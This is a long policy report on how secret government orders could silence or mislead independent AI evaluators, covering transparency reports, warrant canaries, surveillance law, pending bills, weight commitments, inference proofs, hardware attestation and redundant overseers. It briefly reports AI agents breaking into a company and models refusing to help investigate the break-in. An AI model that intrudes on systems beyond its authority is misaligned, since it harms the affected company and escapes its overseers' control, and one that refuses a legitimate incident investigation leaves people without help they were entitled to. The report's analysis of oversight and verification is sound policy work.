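Anthropic's transparency reports cover requests for users' data. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 20 requests for details such as names and email addresses, and two for content such as prompts and answers. It had received no ordinary requests in the first half of the year. For national security demands, it uses the narrowest bands and accepts the one-year delay. It reported 0–99 for both 2023 and 2024, so readers cannot tell whether it received any. If it keeps using this method, it cannot publish a figure for 2026 until the end of 2027.

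OpenAI reports many more requests. It received 224 for account details and 75 for content in the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 and 146 for the first half of 2026. For national security demands, OpenAI chose to report a combined figure every six months, which avoids a delay but requires a wider band. It reported 0–249 for late 2025.

Google's *United States national security requests for user information* separates NSLs from FISA demands and publishes the text of individual NSLs once their gag orders end. This makes it the most detailed of the three. However, its figures cover Google's services generally and do not appear to separate the Gemini chatbot from products such as Gmail.

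None of these reports counts orders about models. Anthropic announced the June 2026 export order separately, and OpenAI did the same with the request to limit GPT-5.6. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists uses OpenAI has ruled out, such as mass domestic surveillance, but does not record what governments have asked the company to do.

The banding law covers only NSLs and FISA demands, so developers could fill this gap by publishing the number of export letters, Defense Production Act orders and other binding demands about their models, except any that a separate law or court order kept secret. They could also count informal requests to delay or limit a release. Regular counts would show whether June 2026 was an isolated case, and a developer that had always reported such orders would find it harder to leave one out quietly.

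### A canary for an evaluator

An evaluator could adapt the canary that Riseup adopted after its false alarm. Riseup's *Canary Statement* now covers only serious events, such as losing control of its systems or being forced to change them. Riseup renews it on four fixed dates a year. It adds a digital signature, so readers can check who wrote the statement, and a link to a recent news story, which proves that nobody signed it far in advance. An evaluator's version might read:

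> As of 1 February 2027, we know of no government order, in any country, that has made us change, delay or withhold a finding since 1 November 2026. We know of no order in that period that has made us give a government a developer's confidential material. No order prevents us from telling readers about a gap in our evidence that affects our conclusions. We will publish our next statement by 1 May 2027.

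This wording covers the harms that matter to readers and excludes routine legal demands, such as a subpoena about an employee's pay. It would complement the redaction statements METR already prints, because it also covers orders to hand over evidence even when those orders don't change the published findings.

The words "we know of" are necessary, but they are also the statement's main weakness because the canary, like a redaction statement, cannot cover an order that a developer has hidden from the evaluator. The canary also leaves out unofficial pressure, such as an official asking an evaluator to soften a report. Such a request is not an order, and covering every one would make the canary lapse too easily.

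A lapse would also be hard to interpret. Secret orders to evaluators are probably rare, which raises the share of lapses that would be false alarms. If only 1% of evaluators in the invented example had received an order, a lapse would indicate a 14% chance that the evaluator had received one, even if canaries were carefully maintained. Small organisations also miss deadlines. Riseup, for example, promised to renew its canary on 1 November 2026 and signed it a day late.

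Readers who correctly guessed that an order existed would still not know which report it affected. The evaluator could publish a separate canary for each assessment, but a lapse would then point to a particular developer and perhaps alert the suspect. A court would also have more reason to treat such a specific lapse as a disclosure. The evaluator could not safely resume the same canary until the gag order ended, so readers could not detect a second order before then.

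Government institutes could hardly use a canary. UK AISI would need ministers' approval to publish one, and those ministers belong to the government that might issue the order.

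## Laws and court procedures proposed to protect overseers

An evaluator under a gag order can speak freely only if officials give permission, a court lifts the order or the law changes. Legislators have added checks on secret government powers since the 1970s, and some of these could already help AI evaluators a little. Three bills in Congress would create new rules for examining advanced models, but their sponsors have promoted them as protection against dangerous models, not secret orders.

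### Checks that already exist

The FISA court normally hears only from the government. In 2006 it secretly allowed the NSA to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, and nobody argued the other side. In 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, Congress created a panel of outside advocates. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. Advocates need security clearances. They can argue for privacy or explain technology to the judge, but they cannot appeal.

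These advocates have sometimes won. In 2018 advocates persuaded the court that the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data were unlawful because the rules did not require agents to record which searches concerned Americans. The review court upheld that decision in 2019. In an earlier case, in 2015, an advocate argued that the FBI was searching the data too freely for evidence of ordinary crimes, but the judge disagreed.

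If the government asked the court to order a developer to exempt a program from the developer's safety monitoring, the request would probably raise a new question. The panel can include technical experts, so the court could in principle appoint an evaluator with a security clearance to explain how the order would affect the monitoring. The evaluator might persuade the judge to narrow the order, but could not tell colleagues or readers anything about the case.

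The FBI's reviews of national security letters can end a gag order without a lawsuit. By 2019 they had ended the gag orders on roughly 750 letters, a tiny share of the total, according to documents EFF obtained by suing. The FBI judges its own orders in these reviews. The first scheduled review comes after three years, and by then the developer may have replaced the model that an evaluator was testing. When the FBI ends a gag order, it notifies the company that received the letter, but it has no duty to find evaluators who published findings without knowing about the order.

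Inspectors general are watchdogs inside federal departments, with access to nearly all of their records. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general examined 77 FBI case files and found that 22% contained unreported violations involving national security letters. He also found more than 700 emergency letters agents had used to get phone records without a national security letter or subpoena. In 2019 a later inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to the FISA court to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

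The Commerce Department's inspector general could already examine the June 2026 export order or any attempt to alter CAISI's findings. But such inquiries usually come years later, and inspectors general have become easier to remove in practice. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not notifying Congress, but she did not reinstate them.

Britain's judicial commissioners, who must approve each technical capability notice, seldom refuse surveillance warrants. Officials may drop weak requests, or the commissioners may defer to officials. The commissioners also depend on what the agencies tell them. It emerged in 2019 that commissioners had approved warrants for MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, partly on the basis of incorrect assurances about how it stored people's data.

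Section 237 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act lets people give the Act's commissioners information for their work despite other legal restrictions, except those in data protection law. An embedded evaluator in London that discovered a secret notice could therefore report it to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner without breaking the ban on disclosure. The commissioner could investigate, but the evaluator still could not tell its readers. The prime minister can also keep sensitive parts of the commissioner's annual report from the public.

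American agencies must also report to committees of Congress. The FBI, for example, must inform the intelligence and judiciary committees about its national security letters twice a year. Legislators who find abuses through these reports may not be able to make them public. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the law behind the phone records programme. Secrecy rules stopped him from explaining, and the public learned the details only from Snowden two years later.

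A company cannot report a national security letter to a congressional committee on its own initiative, because the statute does not list legislators or inspectors general among the people the company may tell. Export law, however, requires the Commerce Department to give licensing information to the relevant committee if the chair or senior minority member asks.

### The senators' letter of 3 August 2026

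Five Democratic senators asked the government to explain how it decides who may use new AI models. The letter, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), went to six senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Kirsten Gillibrand signed it with Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

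The senators accepted that officials may have had real security concerns in June, but they objected to the process and argued that it could push customers towards Chinese models. As evidence, they wrote that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after Anthropic suspended its models. They also wrote that the company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in, because American models refused to help. The second example is about the models' own safeguards, so it is poor evidence against government orders.

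Four of their nine questions directly concern oversight. They asked which laws the government would use to restrict models, and whether it would again use export controls against foreigners inside the United States. They also asked whether independent experts could help with the government's benchmark, and under what legal authority. They asked how a company could respond to a restriction, including whether it would get notice, a chance to present technical evidence, a deadline for the decision and an appeal.

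In their fourth question, the senators asked about changes to a model that officials request "formally or informally", including under threat of an export order. They wanted to know what legal authority allows such requests and how officials record them under federal records and freedom of information laws. This question is the most useful of the nine for evaluators, because an informal request may otherwise leave no document for an inspector general, a committee or a court to find.

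An agency can ignore a letter from individual senators, but a committee can issue a subpoena. In late October the government was still withholding its records on the pre-release framework. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Lutnick will appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. That committee oversees export controls, so its members could ask him the same questions in person, although legislators are mainly interested in Nvidia chips that may have reached China. The article also reports that the White House's "SI Force" has told developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. That gives outside experts a role in checking companies, but not the government's benchmark.

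In March, six senators wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, xAI and other AI companies about secrecy in military contracts (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). They asked whether any contract limited what a company could tell Congress, and whether engineers with security clearances could warn company leaders without clearances that the military was misusing a model. An evaluator would face the same problem if its embedded staff had clearances but its director did not.

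### Three federal bills

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.

The oldest of the three proposals is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not a formal co-sponsor of the new version. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In September he had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising ideas. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican formally behind any of the three current versions.

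In the table, "unclear" means that the comparison by Hashim and colleagues leaves the point open. The bill itself may still settle it.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Private organisations with a government licence | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Department | The government, which must approve each advanced model before release | The Commerce Secretary |
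| Who learns of a secret order | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| What the public can read | In the July text, developers' safety frameworks and their reasons for changing them | Unclear | Unclear, though the sponsors promise more transparency |
| Who can appeal | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, though the sponsors promise due process |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a licensing system that could both protect private verifiers and expose them to government pressure. A verifier would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and disclose its funding, but the licensing rules contain no comparable requirement for independence from the government, which would issue the licences. The rules do list grounds on which the Commerce Department must revoke a licence, which is better for a verifier than depending on officials' goodwill.

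Under the bill, a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be unsafe. It can defend itself by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended a fix, and that the developer failed to act. If a gag order had stopped it from reporting the weakness, it would not have that defence and could lose its licence because it obeyed the order. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so a verifier might not have to consider how the government uses a model.

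According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the July version of the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model by emergency order, even for use inside the company that built it. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for letting officials intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That is a narrower test than Commerce applied in June. The bill tracker PolicyRisk reports that verifiers' reports to Commerce would be exempt from freedom of information requests. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for outsiders to notice if officials ignored a warning.

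The SAFE AI Act would solve the problem of access more thoroughly, because government evaluators would not need a developer's permission to enter. But the Commerce Department would both employ these evaluators and issue export orders. An evaluator who found that an export order had disrupted safety work would have to criticise her own employer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "due process" and "targeted emergency authority" without explaining either. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the bill would take 18 months to start, so developers and evaluators could face emergency orders well before the rest of the system existed.

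Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would limit the government's power to block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

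If Congress applied the same test to export orders, Lutnick would have needed much stronger evidence in June than a disputed jailbreak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) objects that the draft arguably makes it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Both points can be right, because a high threshold restrains officials whether their reasons are good or bad. A right to a quick appeal would restrain bad orders and interfere less with good ones than a high threshold does.

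### State audit and whistleblower laws

States have moved faster than Congress, though cautiously. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while modest ones that resemble companies' existing practice have become law. Illinois SB 315 goes further than most by requiring independent audits from 2028. A required audit is harder for a developer to cancel than a voluntary one, but a state law cannot free the auditor from a federal gag order.

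California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, did not require independent audits when it passed. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California is among the many governments that now want them. SB 53 does require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and reports on new models, but they may redact material to protect trade secrets or national security, or to comply with federal law. A developer that does so must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full version for five years, so a later investigator could recover what a gag order had hidden.

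SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It protects employees who manage serious safety risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally. The protection covers only employees, so it probably does not extend to an evaluator's embedded staff. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's implementation of the law to influence AI policy well beyond the state.

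Federal proposals differ in how they treat whistleblowers. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticised the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect independent contractors as well as employees. Its protection might cover a paid evaluator such as Accenture, but METR would have a weaker claim because it works unpaid.

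In September, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other groups urged the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent, and to leave states free to go further. State officials could act as a second set of overseers. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that an earlier draft of the federal bill let state attorneys general receive all non-public audit information, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". The bill's July text kept a version of this provision.

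An existing federal law would limit what those attorneys general could do with the information. In 2006 several states tried to find out whether phone companies had given the NSA their customers' records, and the Justice Department sued to stop them. In 2008 Congress barred states from investigating a communications provider's alleged help to an intelligence agency or making the provider disclose it. If a developer counts as a provider, a state attorney general who noticed an unexplained gap in an audit could not make the company reveal that surveillance caused the gap. Congress would have to amend that law for state oversight to work against secret federal orders.

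### Safe harbours for researchers

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking developers to offer one for good-faith safety testing. It would protect researchers from being sued or losing their accounts for testing a model's safeguards. As Stanford HAI describes it, the proposal draws on computer security, where many software companies promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly. Since 2022, the Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law.

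A developer's safe harbour would help outsiders who have no contract with the developer, but it could not protect them from a government. A foreign researcher with a safe harbour would still have needed a licence to use Fable 5 in June. A statute could go further by protecting researchers who report a dangerous flaw to the responsible agency and give it time to respond before publishing. It would be hard to tell honest researchers from attackers who claim to be doing research. A safe harbour might therefore need some form of registration, which would exclude some of the independent researchers it was meant to help.

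Evaluators' financial dependence on AI companies is another weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now depend on tests by developers or by firms that developers select. The body would reduce that dependence, but if it also collected the evaluators' evidence, a government could get many developers' secrets by serving one order on it.

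### Four possible disclosure rules

None of these proposals deals fully with an evaluator that knows about a secret order, or with one whose findings are wrong because it does not know about the order. Four rules could help, though most extend existing legal devices and are not formal proposals for AI.

| Possible rule | What it builds on | Has anyone proposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| A company under a gag order may tell one named evaluator with a security clearance, who may ask a judge to review the order's effect on published safety findings | The FBI's power to approve extra recipients, and the FISA court's cleared advocates | Extension only |
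| An evaluator may publish what it withheld after one year, unless a judge renews the gag order | Reviews of national security letters | Extension for safety findings, but the House passed a similar limit for ordinary gag orders in 2023 |
| Officials must record every request to delay, restrict or change a model or a safety report, with the date, the sender and the legal authority, and send the record to Congress within 30 days | Federal records law | Five senators asked how officials record such requests, but did not draft a rule |
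| No official may order anyone to publish a false safety finding or give an evaluator false evidence | Court rulings against forced speech, and California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | Extension only |

Officials would object to the first rule because every extra person who knows about an order makes a leak more likely. More seriously, an evaluator who learns the secret reason for a gap in a company's monitoring may no longer be free to report the gap. The right to go to a judge is therefore essential. Without it, officials could use the rule to stop an evaluator from publishing something it had discovered on its own. The judge could order the government to approve a short public warning, for example that the findings do not cover every version of the system.

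A fixed time limit would work badly for long intelligence operations. A foreign agent may use the same account for years, and publication after one year would reveal that the FBI was watching. Judges could renew the order, but if they renewed almost every order, the rule would change little. The House bill, the NDO Fairness Act, would have limited gag orders on warrants and subpoenas to 90 days at a time, but the Senate never voted on it. A one-year limit is easier for investigators to accept, but a year is a long time to withhold a safety finding. An evaluator could reduce the harm from the delay by withdrawing an unreliable conclusion early and explaining it later, though even an unexplained withdrawal might alert a suspect.

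A duty to record informal requests could discourage useful conversations. Officials who learn of an attack need to warn a developer quickly, and either side may say less if Congress will read a record of the conversation. Officials could also evade the rule by making requests by phone and not recording them. Limiting the duty to requests for action would exempt ordinary warnings, and requiring companies to keep their own records would make it easier to detect requests that officials left out.

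The records could also help in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that officials had pressured social media companies to remove posts, because the plaintiffs could not show that government pressure had caused the removals. An evaluator that lost access to a model would have the same difficulty showing that government pressure was the cause. This rule also fits the known cases best. The White House's requests to limit GPT-5.6 and to keep new models from UK AISI were both informal, and a dated record would have shown whether the UK AISI request came before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

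The ban on false findings seems the easiest to defend, but it could make secrecy harder to keep. If officials could never make METR publish a false redaction statement, readers would treat a missing statement as a sign of a secret order. Officials might then try harder to keep evaluators from learning about orders. The rule would therefore also have to cover false evidence. Otherwise, a developer could give an evaluator a doctored list of programs exempt from monitoring, and the evaluator would publish a false finding in good faith, without being ordered to lie. The government could still withhold the list, but the evaluator would know that it had not seen it.

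## Technical records and overseers in several countries

Developers can publish numbers that show whether a model has changed since an evaluator tested it. A gag order can stop a company from speaking, but it cannot alter numbers the company has already published. Oversight can also survive a gag order if evaluators in several countries examine the same model, because a government may be unable to silence them all. A government could exploit gaps in both protections.

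### Committing to a model's weights

A cryptographic commitment is a short fingerprint of a file, such as a model's weights, that the file's owner can publish. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), it must be hiding, so that a competitor learns nothing about the weights from the fingerprint. It must also be binding, so that the developer cannot feasibly find different weights that fit the same fingerprint.

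1. Before the tests begin, the developer joins the weights to a long random number and puts the result through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string. In symbols, c = H(w, r), where w is the weights, r is the random number and c is the fingerprint.

2. The developer publishes c with the date, and people in other countries can keep copies.

3. The evaluator confirms that the model it is testing has this fingerprint, for example by watching the developer's computers repeat the calculation.

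4. Months later, the evaluator repeats the calculation on the model that customers are using. If even one weight has changed, the result will not match c.

If a government had secretly ordered the developer to retrain the model in the meantime, step 4 would reveal the change but not the reason. The developer could not produce a false match even if a court told it to, but it could refuse the check, or publish a new fingerprint and call the change an update. Developers update their models often, so a new fingerprint is weak evidence of a secret order, but it shows that the old test results may no longer apply.

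If the order arrived before step 1, the developer would commit to the altered model and every later check would succeed. Luck and colleagues showed that a developer that knew the audit questions in advance could choose its training data so that a model scored over 99% on the audit but under 30% on new questions of the same kind. The fingerprint would still match, because the model never changed. The researchers found six of nine published auditing schemes at least partly vulnerable. An evaluator can prevent this by choosing new questions after the developer has committed to a model.

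### Proving which model answered

Step 4 requires access to the developer's servers, which customers do not have. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that did not statistically match those from the official weights. Cost-cutting is a more likely explanation than government orders, since a compressed or smaller model is cheaper to run.

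A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that the committed model produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. Such proofs used to be far too slow, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts their usual overhead at 1,000 times or more. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a faster system, FlashProve. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. At that overhead, proving every answer from a popular chatbot would still take too much computation.

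Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. Anchuri and colleagues propose one in which the developer commits to the intermediate values the model calculates on the way to an answer. The customer's software then checks a few random paths from the output back to the input. This takes the developer milliseconds, but the formal guarantee only covers cases where the developer swaps in a model that behaves very differently. The check also reveals some information about the model. The researchers tested the method on Llama-2-7B, which is much smaller than today's leading models.

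*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead by checking only a random sample of answers. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, then demands proof of the answers it received. The system slowed the models by 1% or less. In the paper's example, the developer cheats on 10% of requests, and an audit has a 1% chance of detecting a dishonest answer. The chance of missing the cheating in N audits is (1 − 0.1 × 0.01)^N, which falls to 5% after about 3,000 audits.

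This works well against a company that saves money by giving many customers a cheaper model, but poorly against a targeted order. If an order affected one request in a million, the auditor would need about 300 million audits to reach the same confidence. If it affected only a suspect's account, the auditor would never receive an answer from the altered model. The suspect could ask for a proof, which is one reason a government would object to offering proofs to everyone.

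An evaluator with its own trusted copy of a model can rerun the same prompts and compare the answers, although tiny rounding differences between chips can change the text. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) solved much of this problem by using the same random seed for both copies, after which more than 98% of the tokens (words or parts of words) matched. They could reliably detect heavy compression from 300 tokens, but on one model they struggled to tell a slight change in the randomness setting from ordinary differences between chips. A brief retraining that weakened one safeguard might be similarly hard to detect if it left most answers unchanged.

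### Hardware attestation

Some chips can run software in a sealed area that the computer's operator cannot read or alter. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed record of the software it loaded at launch, which a remote evaluator can check using the manufacturer's certificates. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much this protection slows a server with eight NVIDIA chips. The slowdown in producing answers was about 1–3% on a well-configured system but could be 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and did not test whether the protection resists attack.

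An ordinary attestation does not show which model is running. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the report from an NVIDIA chip identifies its firmware and driver. The company Tinfoil (2026) points out that a server loads the weights after launch, so a basic attestation does not cover them. Tinfoil therefore attests both the expected fingerprint of the weights and the code that checks them as they load. A developer could use the fingerprint it published before the evaluation as the expected one.

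*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting in May, lists several limits. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, protection against sophisticated physical attacks is weak, and current systems are usually impractical for the largest models. Attestation is also unlikely to be enough if a hostile state controls the data centre. Sensors that measure its power use could provide a rougher check without relying on the chips.

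### Public logs

Apple already combines attestation with a public log. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the system, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records a fingerprint of all the server software in the log, and nobody can remove an entry undetected. An iPhone sends a request only to servers that attest to running software listed in the log. The system also hides the user's identity from the equipment that assigns requests to servers, which makes it hard to send a particular person's requests to an altered machine.

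If a government ordered Apple to install a program that copied a suspect's prompts, Apple would have to record the new software in the log. Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of logging it, or once updates are available, whichever is sooner. Researchers could then look for the program, but they might miss a well-disguised one because Apple publishes only part of the source code.

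In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company added a permanent log of the hardware there and bases attestation of the most sensitive components on at least two independent suppliers. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) names Intel, NVIDIA and Google as the sources of the security hardware. These companies are commercially independent, but all three are American, so the US government could in principle pressure all of them.

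Apple's devices work only with server software that Apple has digitally signed. A government could therefore try to force Apple to sign an altered version, much as the FBI tried to with iPhone software in 2016. The new version would still appear in the log. To hide that version, the government would also need Apple to send the suspect's phone an update that stopped the phone from checking the log.

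Signatures give much less protection without a log. Google (2025) promotes signing models so that customers can check where a model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. NVIDIA already signs models in its online catalogue. If a government forced the publisher to alter and sign a model, the signature would still be valid.

### What a secret order could still hide

An AI product's behaviour depends on the model's weights, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and filters that block some requests and answers. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer can change the prompt or filters, or send some users to a different model, without changing the weights that an evaluator tested. Separate versions for particular customers, such as Claude Gov, raise the same problem.

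The table applies when the developer has committed only to the weights of its public model and its log covers the weights and software on its public servers.

| Secretly ordered change | Later check of the weights | Attestation with a public log | Proof of which model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the public model | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Changing the system prompt or weakening a filter | Hidden | Visible only if the log covers prompts and filters | Usually hidden |
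| Running a separate government version | Hidden | Hidden if it runs on other servers | Hidden from everyone except its users |
| Copying a user's conversations | Hidden | Visible if the program runs on a logged server | Hidden |
| Forced signing of an altered public model | Visible | Visible, unless the user's device stops checking the log | Visible |

A developer could close some of these gaps by also publishing fingerprints of its prompts and filters. But it may need to change a filter within hours of an attack, so evaluators would have to investigate many harmless changes. Evaluators would also need a full list of the developer's models, because a fingerprint cannot reveal a version they haven't been told about.

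Tang (2026) argues in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders cannot currently confirm that the system they are using is the one the developer tested. Tang proposes that the developer publish a fingerprint of every version it releases and record its safety tests inside trusted hardware. The developer would also place an identical copy of the model in escrow, to be released when, for example, public models have overtaken it on every risk the developer tracks. Researchers could then repeat the tests and might discover a secret change to the tested model years later, even if everyone involved had stayed silent.

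### Three evaluators and one order

Several evaluators are harder to silence than one. Suppose three evaluators find the same dangerous flaw, and a government has a 0.2 chance of silencing each one. If the chances are independent, the chance that it silences all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Having three evaluators offers no protection if the government instead orders the developer to cut off all three before they finish their work. Suppose there is a 5% chance of such an order, and that otherwise the government must silence each evaluator separately, with a 0.8% chance of silencing all three. The chance that nobody can publish is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8%.

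| Invented example | Chance that nobody can publish |
|---|---|
| One evaluator | 20% |
| Three independent evaluators | 0.8% |
| Three evaluators, with a 5% chance of one order that stops them all | 5.8% |
| Four evaluators, with the same 5% chance | 5.2% |

A fourth evaluator helps very little, because most of the remaining risk comes from a single order that stops them all. The example also assumes that all three evaluators find the flaw. If only one does, and there is no such order, the chance of silence goes back to 20%.

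The most obvious weakness these overseers share is that METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI all need a developer's permission to test its closed models, so one government order to a developer could affect all three. US export rules can also affect several overseers at once, as the June order showed. Many US allies coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries, although each government makes its own licensing decisions.

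Intelligence alliances can also link evaluators in different countries. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and the country that supplies information normally controls its further release. In 2010 British ministers tried to keep seven paragraphs about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee, out of a court judgment because the information came from the United States. The Court of Appeal ordered publication, largely because an American court had already accepted his account of his treatment. If UK AISI's findings relied on American intelligence, British ministers would have a similar reason to withhold them.

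Evaluators in different countries may also share a funder, so a government could weaken several of them at once by putting pressure on one large grant-maker. Paying for evaluations from a common pool would create the same weakness.

Evaluators are therefore safer if they get their access in different ways. One could work inside the developer under a contract, the European AI Office could use its legal powers, and a third could test a downloaded copy of an open model. No arrangement offers all three kinds of access to a closed American model, and the European AI Office could still face a conflict with US export law. For their highest level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues recommend several teams "with no shared dependencies", perhaps from more than one country. In January 2026 they considered audits at that level infeasible, but thought they might become possible in late 2027 if major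 investment began soon.

### The security cost of more access

Every additional evaluator with deep access is another target for spies and thieves. If each had, to use an invented figure, an independent 2% chance of leaking a model's weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with three evaluators and 18% with ten. A leak would be serious because thieves could run the model without its developer's safeguards, and nobody could recall it.

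Developers can reduce the risk by giving each evaluator access to a different part of the company. But then only one evaluator may know about a particular problem, and a government would need to silence only that one. Secure hardware offers a better compromise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains how such hardware could let parties share information only for an agreed purpose, with a digital signature to show that the approved program produced the result. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests on such hardware, which would keep both the model and the test data confidential.

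Anthropic and UK AISI have tried such a system with OpenMined, which develops privacy software, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials used only small models that were not in commercial use. AVERI's test of a Google model also relied on encrypted hardware. For the largest models, evaluators may still have to work on the developer's premises.

Sharing a fingerprint of a model's weights is much safer than sharing the weights themselves. Evaluators in ten countries could each keep a copy of the same fingerprint without learning anything about the model. If developers offered proofs like FlashProve's to ordinary customers, any of these evaluators could use a normal account to check the public model's weights against the fingerprint. A government could then not hide a change to the public model just by ending one evaluator's special access. The check would not reveal a separate government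 version.
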